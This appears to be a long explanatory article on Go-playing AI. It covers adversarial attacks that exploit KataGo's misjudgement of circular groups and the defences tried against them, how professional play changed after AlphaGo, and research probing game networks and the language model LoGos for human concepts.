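*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had objected that double counting could not be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view. KataGo's judgement goes wrong when a large ring is present, wherever the ring's liberties are. Editing the position to break the ring usually corrects the judgement, even if the inner group remains surrounded.

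Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one stone, whose placement either completed the ring or broke it. Up to layer 25, the network's internal values were fairly similar for both positions. At layer 26, a few of the 256 channels (each holds one number for every point on the board) differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with a later one that had trained on circular groups. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the difference disappeared.

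The ring probably matters to the error, since these comparisons show that something in the network responds to whether it is closed. But they do not show that the network counts liberties twice. The error may also begin before the affected channels, because the original and retrained networks already differed markedly some layers earlier, from about layer 16 and especially around layers 21 and 22.

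### Three attempts to repair the gap

If scarce examples are part of the cause, adding examples should help. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with circular groups. He spent hours adding contrasting cases by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share of games started this way later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more positions that KataGo misjudged. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning, and it lost all 400 games in one test against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in one sample game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in the corner.

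Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the same adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which led KataGo to form a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games against the May network. This adversary built on an earlier one, and its additional training took less than 1% of the computation used to train the May network. Pelrine imitated the new attack against the December network at 4,096 visits and won on his third attempt.

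The second defence relied less on human selection. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the latest KataGo. When KataGo trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. It quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits per move. The last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

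All nine adversaries attacked rings. The attacks differed in the ring's size and position, and most of all in the group inside it, which was large in the second round and very small in the ninth. A person who knows how to defend against one version almost certainly knows how to defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn the versions more or less separately.

Another adversary, trained only against the final KataGo, exploited an elementary mistake. It threatened to cut a connection in the ring, and KataGo protected the connection by filling the ring's last safe liberty. The adversary then captured everything. This attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to beat in some ways. Across those rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

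For the third defence, the team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from any of them, however far apart they are. The team trained this program from scratch by self-play until it was about as strong as a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained against it then won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

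The table gives the results Tseng and colleagues report for adversaries trained against each program. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 47% |
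| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The latest network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, and there appears to be no published test of the attack on a network from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains in the current program.

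### What the transformer result does to Wu's explanation

The counting half of Wu's explanation depends on information spreading gradually from point to point. A transformer does not need to pass information this way, but it also fails on circular groups. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. At the least, a program can have the weakness without using a convolutional network.

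This doesn't prove that Wu is wrong about KataGo. Two networks may arrive at the same wrong answer by different routes. A transformer could also learn to count from neighbour to neighbour, even though its design allows something better, because that method works in almost every training game. Its errors do look similar to KataGo's. The researchers constructed a position on an 11 by 11 board that Black should win, and at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The weaknesses of the two kinds of network also overlap enough that the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

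The half of Wu's argument about scarce examples holds up better. The transformer learned entirely from its own games, without any added positions, so it presumably saw few large rings. Wu's argument would predict its failure, but the experiment can't separate scarcity from other effects of self-play. That would require training a transformer on many rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program that doesn't detect the weakness either, so it is unlikely to exploit it.

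But a shortage of rings in KataGo's training cannot fully explain the failure. After nine rounds of training in which nearly a fifth of its games were against an adversary, KataGo had seen a great many rings, and a new variation still beat it. Those examples may have lacked variety. Someone who understands why a ring is in danger needs only a few examples, because the reason is the same in each. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring, and this leaves open whether it has a general concept of a liberty at all.

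Combining convolutional and transformer layers also helps only partly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) builds such a network and tests it on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, each containing a circular group. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a convolutional one of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### Passing too early

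The first attack the adversary learned, the passing trick, exploits a different kind of failure. In a typical game, the adversary takes one corner and leaves nearly all the rest of the board to KataGo, apart from some scattered stones that cannot survive. KataGo passes, as a human player well might. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the computer counts the board as it stands. The adversary scores its corner, but KataGo scores nothing for the large area around the scattered stones, because that area touches stones of both colours. If the players had first removed the dead stones, as people do, KataGo would have won easily.

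KataGo failed to apply the scoring rule of the game it was playing, though the scattered stones may well have been dead in any sense that matters to people. In 250 games without search, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. Wang and colleagues reject the defence that KataGo understood the game and lost on a technicality. They had switched off its optional settings for human-style scoring, its training had included many games under the rules in use, and the network's input specifies which rules apply.

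This weakness is much less serious than the one involving circular groups. The adversary beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games, but could not beat KataGo with 32 or more visits of search, because looking a few moves ahead shows that passing loses. KataGo at its usual settings therefore doesn't have this weakness. A rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has useful moves also stopped the attack completely.

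### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues found an attack that does not use rings. Their adversary steers KataGo into adding a stone to one that is already in danger, then captures both. KataGo could normally recapture the single stone that took them, but that would recreate the position from before KataGo added its stone, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that had been dead, which ruins KataGo's position.

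The gift is a strange mistake, because KataGo had trained with superko and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing from offering the stones. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its success fell steeply when KataGo searched more. After Wu added examples to the training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

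Pelrine could reproduce the gift only when KataGo used little or no search, and he failed at 256 and 512 visits. He had to make the gift attractive enough for KataGo to consider it, but not so attractive that its search would follow the consequences a few moves further. In a circular attack, the attacker can arrange for KataGo's decisive mistake to come almost any number of moves before the capture, which is one reason the attack works against far more search.

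### Ladders and the Flying Dagger

Some gaps were known long before anyone trained an adversary. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, report that many programs misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move, although each side has only one sensible move at each step. KataGo's ladder-reading code solved the problem, but programmers can make this kind of repair only if they already know about the gap and can write down the correct answer.

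The Flying Dagger, named after the professional Mi Yuting, is a complicated opening sequence in one corner. Some of its variations require unusual moves, and a player who misses one falls behind at once. Early versions of KataGo played it badly, and Wu corrected this by adding a large collection of its variations to the training games. Tseng and colleagues did not have that collection when they trained their transformer. Ryan Li, a professional, played the Flying Dagger in his first game against the transformer, gained a large early advantage when the transformer misplayed it, and won. He agreed to avoid the sequence in the second game, and the transformer won.

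Wang and colleagues also constructed a position in which Black has several columns of stones with gaps between them and can capture a large white group by connecting them all. Black needs only one rule, which is to connect two columns whenever White plays between them and otherwise to connect any two that are still apart. A person who has seen the rule can follow it to the end without reading ahead. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers think this is because Black has to answer correctly throughout a long sequence, and a single mistake loses the game.

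## What human players get wrong: what programs have shown about professional play

Professionals also had gaps in their understanding, and some lasted for generations. They could study a single opening position for months between games, and still agreed on judgements that programs later overturned. Careless mistakes or a lack of time to calculate therefore don't explain these errors.

### An invasion that professionals avoided

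Suppose Black has a stone at the 4-4 point in the lower left corner, where the first number counts lines from the left edge and the second counts lines from the bottom. White invades at 3-3, diagonally between Black's stone and the corner. Black blocks at 3-4, White extends to 4-3, and Black extends to 5-4. White now has two stones in the corner with room to live, and Black has a row of three above them, facing the centre.

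Before AlphaGo, professionals seldom invaded this way in the opening. They could read the sequence, which is only a few moves long, but they believed that Black's wall was worth more than White's corner while most of the board was empty, and that White should wait until the wall would be less useful. Programs invaded early and won, and professionals soon did the same. If the programs are right, the professionals' evaluation was biased, and reading further ahead could not have corrected it. In *Why humans fail against AI* (2018), a discussion on a Go forum, the amateur Bill Spight rated programs above professionals at judging influence, the benefit that outward-facing stones provide elsewhere on the board.

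Professionals also used to add an exchange in the same corner. White plays at 2-4, around the end of Black's row, and Black stops the advance at 2-5. White connects at 2-3, and Black protects a cutting point at 3-5. White gets a slightly larger corner and keeps the turn, so the exchange seemed to have no drawback, but it also makes Black's row much more solid. Programs often leave it out so that White can still attack the row later. John Fairbairn, one of the compilers of the GoGoD database of professional games, mentioned this exchange in the forum discussion as an example of professional habit, along with the early shoulder hit, a move diagonally above an enemy stone that presses it towards the edge. According to the professional O Meien, players just hadn't thought about shoulder hits that early, so they made their error before they began comparing moves.

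A joseki is a standard sequence that gives both sides a fair result in one corner, and players tended to complete it once they had started. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, says programs taught people that they can leave any joseki unfinished if something elsewhere on the board matters more. Players had a sound idea of a fair exchange, but they relied on it even when the rest of the board had changed what was fair.

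Some old rules turned out to be overstated rather than wrong. When White invades at 3-3, Black can block on either side, and the traditional advice was to block on the side with more room to develop. One player in the forum discussion proposed a new proverb, "block the wrong side". Another had compared several networks and found that the choice usually changed the estimated winning chances by less than one percentage point, or by three if Black had a row of three fourth-line stones along one side. These figures suggest that the choice usually matters less than either the old advice or the new proverb implies.

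### How a whole profession can share a gap

Fairbairn suggested that players narrow their list of candidate moves to save time, and seldom suffer for it because their opponents narrow theirs in the same way. A program that trains by playing itself can likewise overlook good moves without losing for it, because its opponent overlooks them too.

An expert's opinion can also settle a question too soon. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a reply that was popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it as worse than the alternatives, and it soon vanished from professional play. He may have been right, but once professionals stopped playing the move, their new games could no longer show whether he was.

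People corrected some gaps without programs. Japanese players avoided opening on the 4-4 point for centuries, but it became standard in the twentieth century. To see how unusual the change after AlphaGo was, Beheim analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He sorted them by their first two moves, counting rotated and mirrored openings as the same. Players had used 256 pairs of moves, but the eight most common covered 90% of the games. Beheim then calculated how much the mix of openings changed from each period to the next.

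The figure jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The fall means that the mix of openings was changing more slowly, but it doesn't show that players returned to their old openings. The jump was modest by historical standards. Players in the 1920s and 1930s introduced far more new openings, and no new family of openings appeared after AlphaGo. Programs trained without human games also settled on many of the openings that people already preferred. Beheim takes this as evidence against the suggestion that humans had never been very good at Go.

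An invasion at the 3-3 point comes too late to appear in the first two moves. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined the first eight alternating moves in each corner. They found 80,952 such patterns in games from 2003 to 2021, and compared the years before and after February 2017, when the program Leela became available to the public. The previously dominant patterns quickly became rare. The most common pattern of the later period had almost never appeared earlier, but it soon made up 18.7% of the total. The new patterns also gave the two sides more equal chances, by a program's estimates. The two studies are compatible because players kept the main families of openings but changed what they did in the corners.

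The change also reduced variety. The four most common patterns had made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, and then their share rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also used a standard measure of concentration, the sum of every pattern's squared share. It rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to 0.05, the value for 20.

### Scoring seventy years of professional moves

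A change in fashion does not have to be an improvement. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the winning chances after that move and after the professional's. The score for the professional's move was

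$$\text{quality} = 100 - (w_{\text{KataGo}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional scores 97.

After adjusting for differences between individual players, the researchers found that the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. They had expected steady progress before AlphaGo, but found only small exceptions to the flat trend. One was a slight improvement in the first ten moves during the 1980s, which later disappeared. They suggest that players may have found better openings, failed to see how good these openings were, and given them up.

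The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence different from that of every earlier game in the database. This move tended to come earlier in the game after AlphaGo. Before AlphaGo, new moves were worse than familiar ones by an average of 0.61 points, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60.

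The timing suggests that programs caused the improvement, but other things also changed after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence. Professionals serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. Other research the paper summarises put the gain at more than half a percentage point within a year and about two points in less than two years, with younger players gaining considerably more.

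### When a program is a fair judge

All these scores depend on the program's judgement being right. KataGo can be confidently wrong about a large circular group, so a professional who defended such a group correctly could lose points for it. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, which also uses KataGo as a judge.

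Circular groups can't explain the trend Shin and colleagues found, because dangerous ones are very rare and the study stops at move 60. A more serious worry is that professionals learned from programs like KataGo, and KataGo then graded their moves. If the professionals had merely learned to imitate KataGo's choices, their scores would have risen even if their moves were no better. The army comparison does not rule this out, because the same kind of program graded both groups.

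Programs may also share preferences for no good reason. Spight compared this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which were fed at short intervals regardless of what they did and kept repeating whatever they had been doing when the food arrived. A program that happens to favour one opening early in training might reinforce it in the same way. Spight thought agreement among several programs would be good evidence against this. Another player replied that most of the programs were close copies of AlphaGo Zero's design. One program, MiniGo, had opened only on the 3-3 point for nearly all of its training, and its developers suspected that early errors had left it stuck on that opening.

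Even a sound estimate can be too rough to show that a move is a mistake. In the same discussion, dfan explained that a program's estimate for the current position becomes more accurate as the search grows, but that the program searches the later moves of its predicted sequence much less. Spight added that if an estimate of 56% has a margin of error of two points, nobody can say that a move rated at 55% is wrong. He also pointed out that the percentage predicts how often the program would win against itself. Even a move that is rightly rated high might be a poor choice for a person who can't find the difficult follow-up.

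The assumption that KataGo's evaluation is correct is safest for averages over many ordinary positions, which resemble most of the positions the programs trained on. It's also reasonable for a single move if the loss is large, persists with more search, and appears in separately trained programs. Programs that choose moves similar to KataGo's beat professionals, so playing more like them is probably an improvement on average. KataGo's evaluation needs support from other evidence when the difference is small, the shape is unusual, or the question is which move suits a human.

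### Copying the answer or learning the reason

Memorising programs' moves does not seem to fully explain why professionals improved after AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues found that move quality rose even when they excluded the roughly 40% of professional moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game in the database. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence of best moves would no longer help.

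They also checked whether moves that looked new had come from programs. They added 600,000 program moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo, and recalculated which human moves were new. The increase in novelty hardly changed.

None of these tests rules out memory completely. A player may have learned a move from another program, or learned KataGo's second choice. A board position can be new as a whole and still contain a familiar corner sequence dozens of moves long, and players can memorise the punishments for common mistakes as well as the best moves. But memory would have to explain the improvement on all of these tests, so some of the gain is probably better judgement.

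Copying has increased too. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose throughout that period, and rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, makes the same move as the program more than 37% of the time. That does not show how much he copies, because strong players often choose the same move independently.

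Choi and colleagues found that the strongest tenth of professionals changed their play the most. By 2021 the ten most common corner patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns these players started, compared with 52.6% for the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that a program shows which move is better without explaining why, so only very skilled players can work out what the move means and how to continue. But the top players could also produce these figures by copying, if they study with programs more than weaker professionals do. We can't tell from the figures which players could explain the new patterns.

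Professionals describe both copying moves from programs and gaining a better understanding of Go from them. Lee Sedol said after his 2016 match that AlphaGo had made him realise he needed to study more. By 2026 he had retired, and he told a magazine that Go is no longer art if players copy "from an answer key" (quoted by towforce, 2026, on a computer chess forum). The magazine article also reports that even leading players do not understand all of the programs' moves. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, said the games made him see Go completely differently. A comment on Karlsson's website describes the professional Michael Redmond exploring a program's suggestions at length and relating them to similar positions from his own experience. Studying this way can teach a player what a move depends on.

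### More fights left unresolved

Cerioli and colleagues found, in tournament games from 1980 to 2026, that professionals have also started to leave more of the board unsettled. They represented each position as a network linking groups of stones with areas that neither side yet controlled. Several times, they added a stone at random and recorded how KataGo's estimates of who would own each point changed. Two parts of the board had a strong link if they were close together and their estimates tended to change together. The researchers also adjusted the links for the groups' liberties and the size of the contested areas.

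The measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows when many parts depend on one another. If four groups form two separate pairs, each with a link of strength *w*, the measure is *w*. If all four groups affect each other with that strength, the measure is 3*w*, and a player can't settle one fight without considering the other three.

Tension in professional games stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled well above its earlier level. AlphaGo appeared too late to have started the increase. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, which introduced a new kind of tree search around 2006. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and the timing alone doesn't show that anyone learned a tenser style from them. Players were also gaining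 better access to online games and large databases.

Beginners create more tension than professionals, because they fight at close quarters and leave weak groups everywhere, so high tension is not in itself a sign of skill. Since 2016, professionals have played slightly closer to the previous move than before, and more often in contact with enemy stones. Programs may have taught them to leave local fights at better moments, but professionals do not leave more often overall.

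The researchers also counted errors, which they defined as moves that lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. While both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning, programs from computer tournaments made errors on 2.1% of their moves and professionals on 4.4%. Over whole games, the rates were 21% for programs and 5% for professionals, because programs gave away points when they were safely ahead and played on in hopeless positions where a person would resign.

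Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves of these close games. Their error rate rose to 5–10% between moves 80 and 150, and approached 15% around moves 170 to 190. The programs' rate stayed low, although few of their games remained close that long. Complexity, tiredness and lack of time could each explain why the professionals' rate rose. A player might find many of the right moves with another half hour, so a high error rate late in the game is weaker evidence of a gap in understanding than an opening that professionals misjudged despite decades of study.

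### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo with two handicap stones, and White received half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7.5. By KataGo's estimate, Shin began each game about 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning, but that estimate assumes equally strong players. According to Morse, FineArt beats professionals about 90% of the time in casual games with the same handicap and a minute per move. In the games against KataGo, Shin had five hours, followed by 30 seconds per move, and KataGo had 20 seconds for every move.

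Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves. KataGo had opened with an unfamiliar approach to a corner. According to Morse, Shin thought the program was playing to exploit him, so he was too cautious at first and then too aggressive. He failed to surround KataGo's stones in the centre and lost the rest of his lead through a miscalculation in the lower right.

In the second game, two days later, KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point under Shin's 4-4 stone in the lower right. Shin chose a long, complicated variation that professionals call the AlphaGo joseki. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the players made 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. Later KataGo counterattacked in the centre, and Shin's estimated chance of winning dropped to 89%, but he won by 4.5 points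 after 290 moves.

Shin used both imitation and understanding in this game. Morse says Shin played the corner perfectly because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. But he had to judge for himself that this was a good game to use them in. Filling a large area early left KataGo less room to recover, which suits a player who starts ahead. He then had to win the central fight without a prepared sequence.

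The third game, on 21 July, was his most convincing. KataGo opened at a 3-4 point instead of a 4-4 point. Shin avoided complicated fighting and built territory along the top and right. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, so he gave up only about seven points of his starting lead.

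Morse thinks Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games. He believes people fall behind when they must judge which of several correctly read variations leads to the best position. This is one teacher's opinion, but it fits the history of the 3-3 invasion, where professionals knew the moves but misjudged the result.

Afterwards Shin told The Korea Times that the program's weakness was being "too perfect", because it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. A human player who is losing will often try a move that a perfect opponent could refute, hoping the actual opponent won't. KataGo normally evaluates moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would, so it gives such a move a low rating. It also has a handicap mode, trained on games in which one copy searches more than the other, that makes it more likely to try moves a weaker opponent may fail to answer.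 According to Morse, the organisers did not use this mode but may switch it on for a future match. Shin's remark therefore describes KataGo as it was set up for this match, and a rematch could be harder.

The commentator and professional player Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from programs, a human would not have found the match easy even with a three-stone handicap. Nobody can test this properly, because players now need to train with programs to compete at Shin's level.

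## What it would take for a program to understand Go as people do

People who want a human-like Go program may want one that makes the moves and mistakes people make, or one that grasps the game as people do, with similar concepts and explanations, an ability to adapt, and some awareness of its own limits. The first kind would be a more natural opponent than KataGo, and developers have already built convincing examples. But a program can imitate players well and still lack most of the qualities of the second kind.

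### Imitating players

Maia, a family of chess networks, learned to predict the moves of online players in particular rating bands. KataGo's human-style network does the same for Go. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li et al., 2025) reports that the network covers 27 ranks, from 18 kyu (a beginner) to 9 dan (a top amateur or professional).

A beginner might fill one of her group's two eyes because she doesn't know why eyes matter. A teacher can infer from this mistake which concept she lacks. The network, when set to her rank, might choose the same move because players of that rank often do. It would probably avoid the move if set to 9 dan, so its mistake is little evidence of what it can distinguish.

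Training a network to imitate strong players is a more plausible way to give it a human understanding of Go. To predict a 9-dan player's move in a new position, the network has to respond to many of the same things as the player. But it learns about these things only as far as they affect moves in its training games. Large rings of stones are very rare in human games too, so the network would see few examples of how people handle them.

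### Holding players' concepts

Researchers use a probe to look for the idea of an eye in a network, because the network has no labelled place where it stores that idea. A probe is a small statistical model that they train on the network's internal values. They run thousands of positions through the network, record the values at one layer, and note which positions contain an eye. The probe learns to predict from the values whether a position contains an eye, and the researchers then test it on new positions. If it does well, the layer holds information about eyes in a form that is easy to extract.

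McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely from self-play. For concepts that take a range of values, such as how freely the pieces can move, their probe was

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

where **z** is the list of 16,384 values at one layer, and the weights **w** and the constant *b* are what the probe learns. A penalty on large weights forces it to rely on few of the values. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one could work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces. As further checks, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

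"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation, and the researchers added 116 of their own. From the tenth layer on, a probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Other probes could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was anticipating replies without any search. Some concepts were hard to find, particularly those about pawns.

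McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out a capture that its search will find, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account.

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used 458,182 comments by reviewers on amateur games. Their probes used a network's internal values to predict which Go terms a comment would contain. They scored each probe by how often it gave a higher rating to a position whose comment used the term than to one whose comment didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared ELF OpenGo, which learned from self-play, with a network that learned to imitate people.

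| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |

These scores are modest partly because reviewers don't bother to mention an obvious atari. When the researchers used simple rules to mark eyes, walls, cuts and ladders on the board itself, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.98. Players' terms were no easier to find in the network that learned from human games than in ELF OpenGo, but ELF OpenGo is also much stronger and receives more information about earlier moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human games. ELF OpenGo is also one of the programs that misjudge large circular groups, so a network can hold readable information about eyes and still make that mistake.

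A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined probes with tests of play. The researchers studied a program trained in the same way as AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and connect the stones. For each concept of this kind, the researchers built 100 positions that the program could win only by making the right connections. By the end of training, the program could use all of the concepts to win.

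The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. The probes detected some information about dead cells, but the program still wasted moves there in 25% of the tests. This is weak evidence that the program had knowledge it didn't use, because dead cells were also harder for the probes to detect than other concepts. A wasted move may make no difference in a game that is already decided, so training did little to discourage such moves.

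The Hex study also found that the program's play improved before the probes' accuracy did. The search found the right moves first, and the network encoded the concepts later, as it learned to predict the moves the search chose. So for part of its training, the program could use a bridge even though its network had little concept of one.

A program that encodes a concept and uses it successfully may still have learned a close substitute for it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes this argument about liberties. Its author had been certain that strong programs would learn such a basic concept robustly, but concluded from KataGo's failure with circular groups that it had learned something similar that worked well enough in training.

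According to a comment on the post, a player treats a group's liberties as a set of points, each counted once, while the simpler method that Wu suspects KataGo uses keeps running totals. The two methods give the same answer for nearly every group except a large ring. Programmers often make the same mistake of keeping running totals in code that follows connections through a network.

Researchers could not use a probe trained on ordinary games to determine which of these concepts KataGo has, because both would give the same answers. They would need to include rings in the test positions. If KataGo uses the simpler method, it lacks the player's concept of a liberty even when it counts liberties correctly. But its use of that method is still a hypothesis, and the transformer's failure on rings makes it less certain. Another reader of the post thought the flawed concept was that of a living group.

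A program could arguably understand Go without players' concepts if it had better ones, so shared concepts may not be necessary for understanding in general. But such a program's understanding would not be human-like, and KataGo's substitute for liberties is not a better concept, because it gives wrong answers.

### Explaining moves

KataGo can show the sequence it predicts after a move and how the score would change, but it can't explain the reasons. Ma and colleagues tried to add explanations by training a language model on Go. They annotated ten million positions with KataGo's candidate moves, added 100,000 human comments, and mixed these with examples of step-by-step reasoning about mathematics and code. The resulting model, LoGos, describes the stones in each area of the board, compares a few moves and chooses one.

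A smaller version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.1% of 1,000 test positions. KataGo's human-style network, when set to 18 kyu, did so in 67.4%, and the best of the general language models tested, all since superseded, did so in 34.3%. Ma and colleagues say LoGos plays at about the level of human professionals.

In the final stage of training, LoGos practised choosing moves and received a reward for each answer. Choosing KataGo's top move earned up to 1 point, its second or third choice up to 0.8, and any of the next seven up to 0.6, with small deductions for misjudging the chance of winning. The reward did not depend on whether the analysis was true, so LoGos could learn to choose good moves even if it described the board incorrectly.

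In October 2026, Chen, Deng and Paullada tested one part of this, recognizing atari, in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*. They gave LoGos further training on Go terms and then showed it 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in the location of one stone. In one position of each pair, a certain move put a group in atari. In the other, the same move did not, because the relocated stone left the group an extra liberty. LoGos judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs. It called the move atari in both positions in 58.1% of the pairs, and in neither position in 25.8%.

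Random guessing on each position would get 25% of the pairs right. LoGos did worse because it usually gave the same answer for both positions in a pair. When its answers differed, both were correct about nine times in ten, so it was somewhat sensitive to the stone that mattered. In a separate analysis of moves that gave atari, it recognised 69.8% of those against groups of two stones and 58.0% of those against groups of five or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have trouble tracking the liberties of larger groups.

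The mistaken labels also went along with bad choices. In the positions where the move wasn't atari, KataGo gave it an average winning chance of 4.6%, against 48.6% for a better move elsewhere. LoGos clearly preferred one of the two moves in only about a tenth of the cases where it wrongly called the first one atari, but when it did, it preferred the bad move 90.8% of the time. The test can't show that the wrong label caused the wrong choice.

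LoGos is one small language model, and its extra training may have affected its performance. Larger models might do much better. Adding a few lines of code to count liberties correctly would stop LoGos from misreporting ataris. Its explanations would then be more accurate, but they still might not give the real reasons for its moves. A professional can also play well and invent her reasons afterwards. An explanation is better evidence of understanding if it also predicts what the player will do when the position changes, and LoGos did badly when the change was a single stone.

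### Changing the board or the rules

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) lists variants of Go that a skilled player could adapt to without relearning the game. The board might be larger or smaller, have holes, or wrap around at the edges like the surface of a doughnut. In First Capture Go, the first player to capture a stone wins. In NoGo, players try to avoid capturing stones. Lake and colleagues asked whether AlphaGo could adapt in the same way.

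KataGo meets part of this challenge. Wu trained a single network on square boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, under different rules for ko and self-capture. The network can handle all of these because its basic operations work the same way at every point on the board and its input includes the rules in force. But it had been trained on those board sizes and rules. The passing trick also shows that the network could receive the right scoring rule and still fail to apply it.

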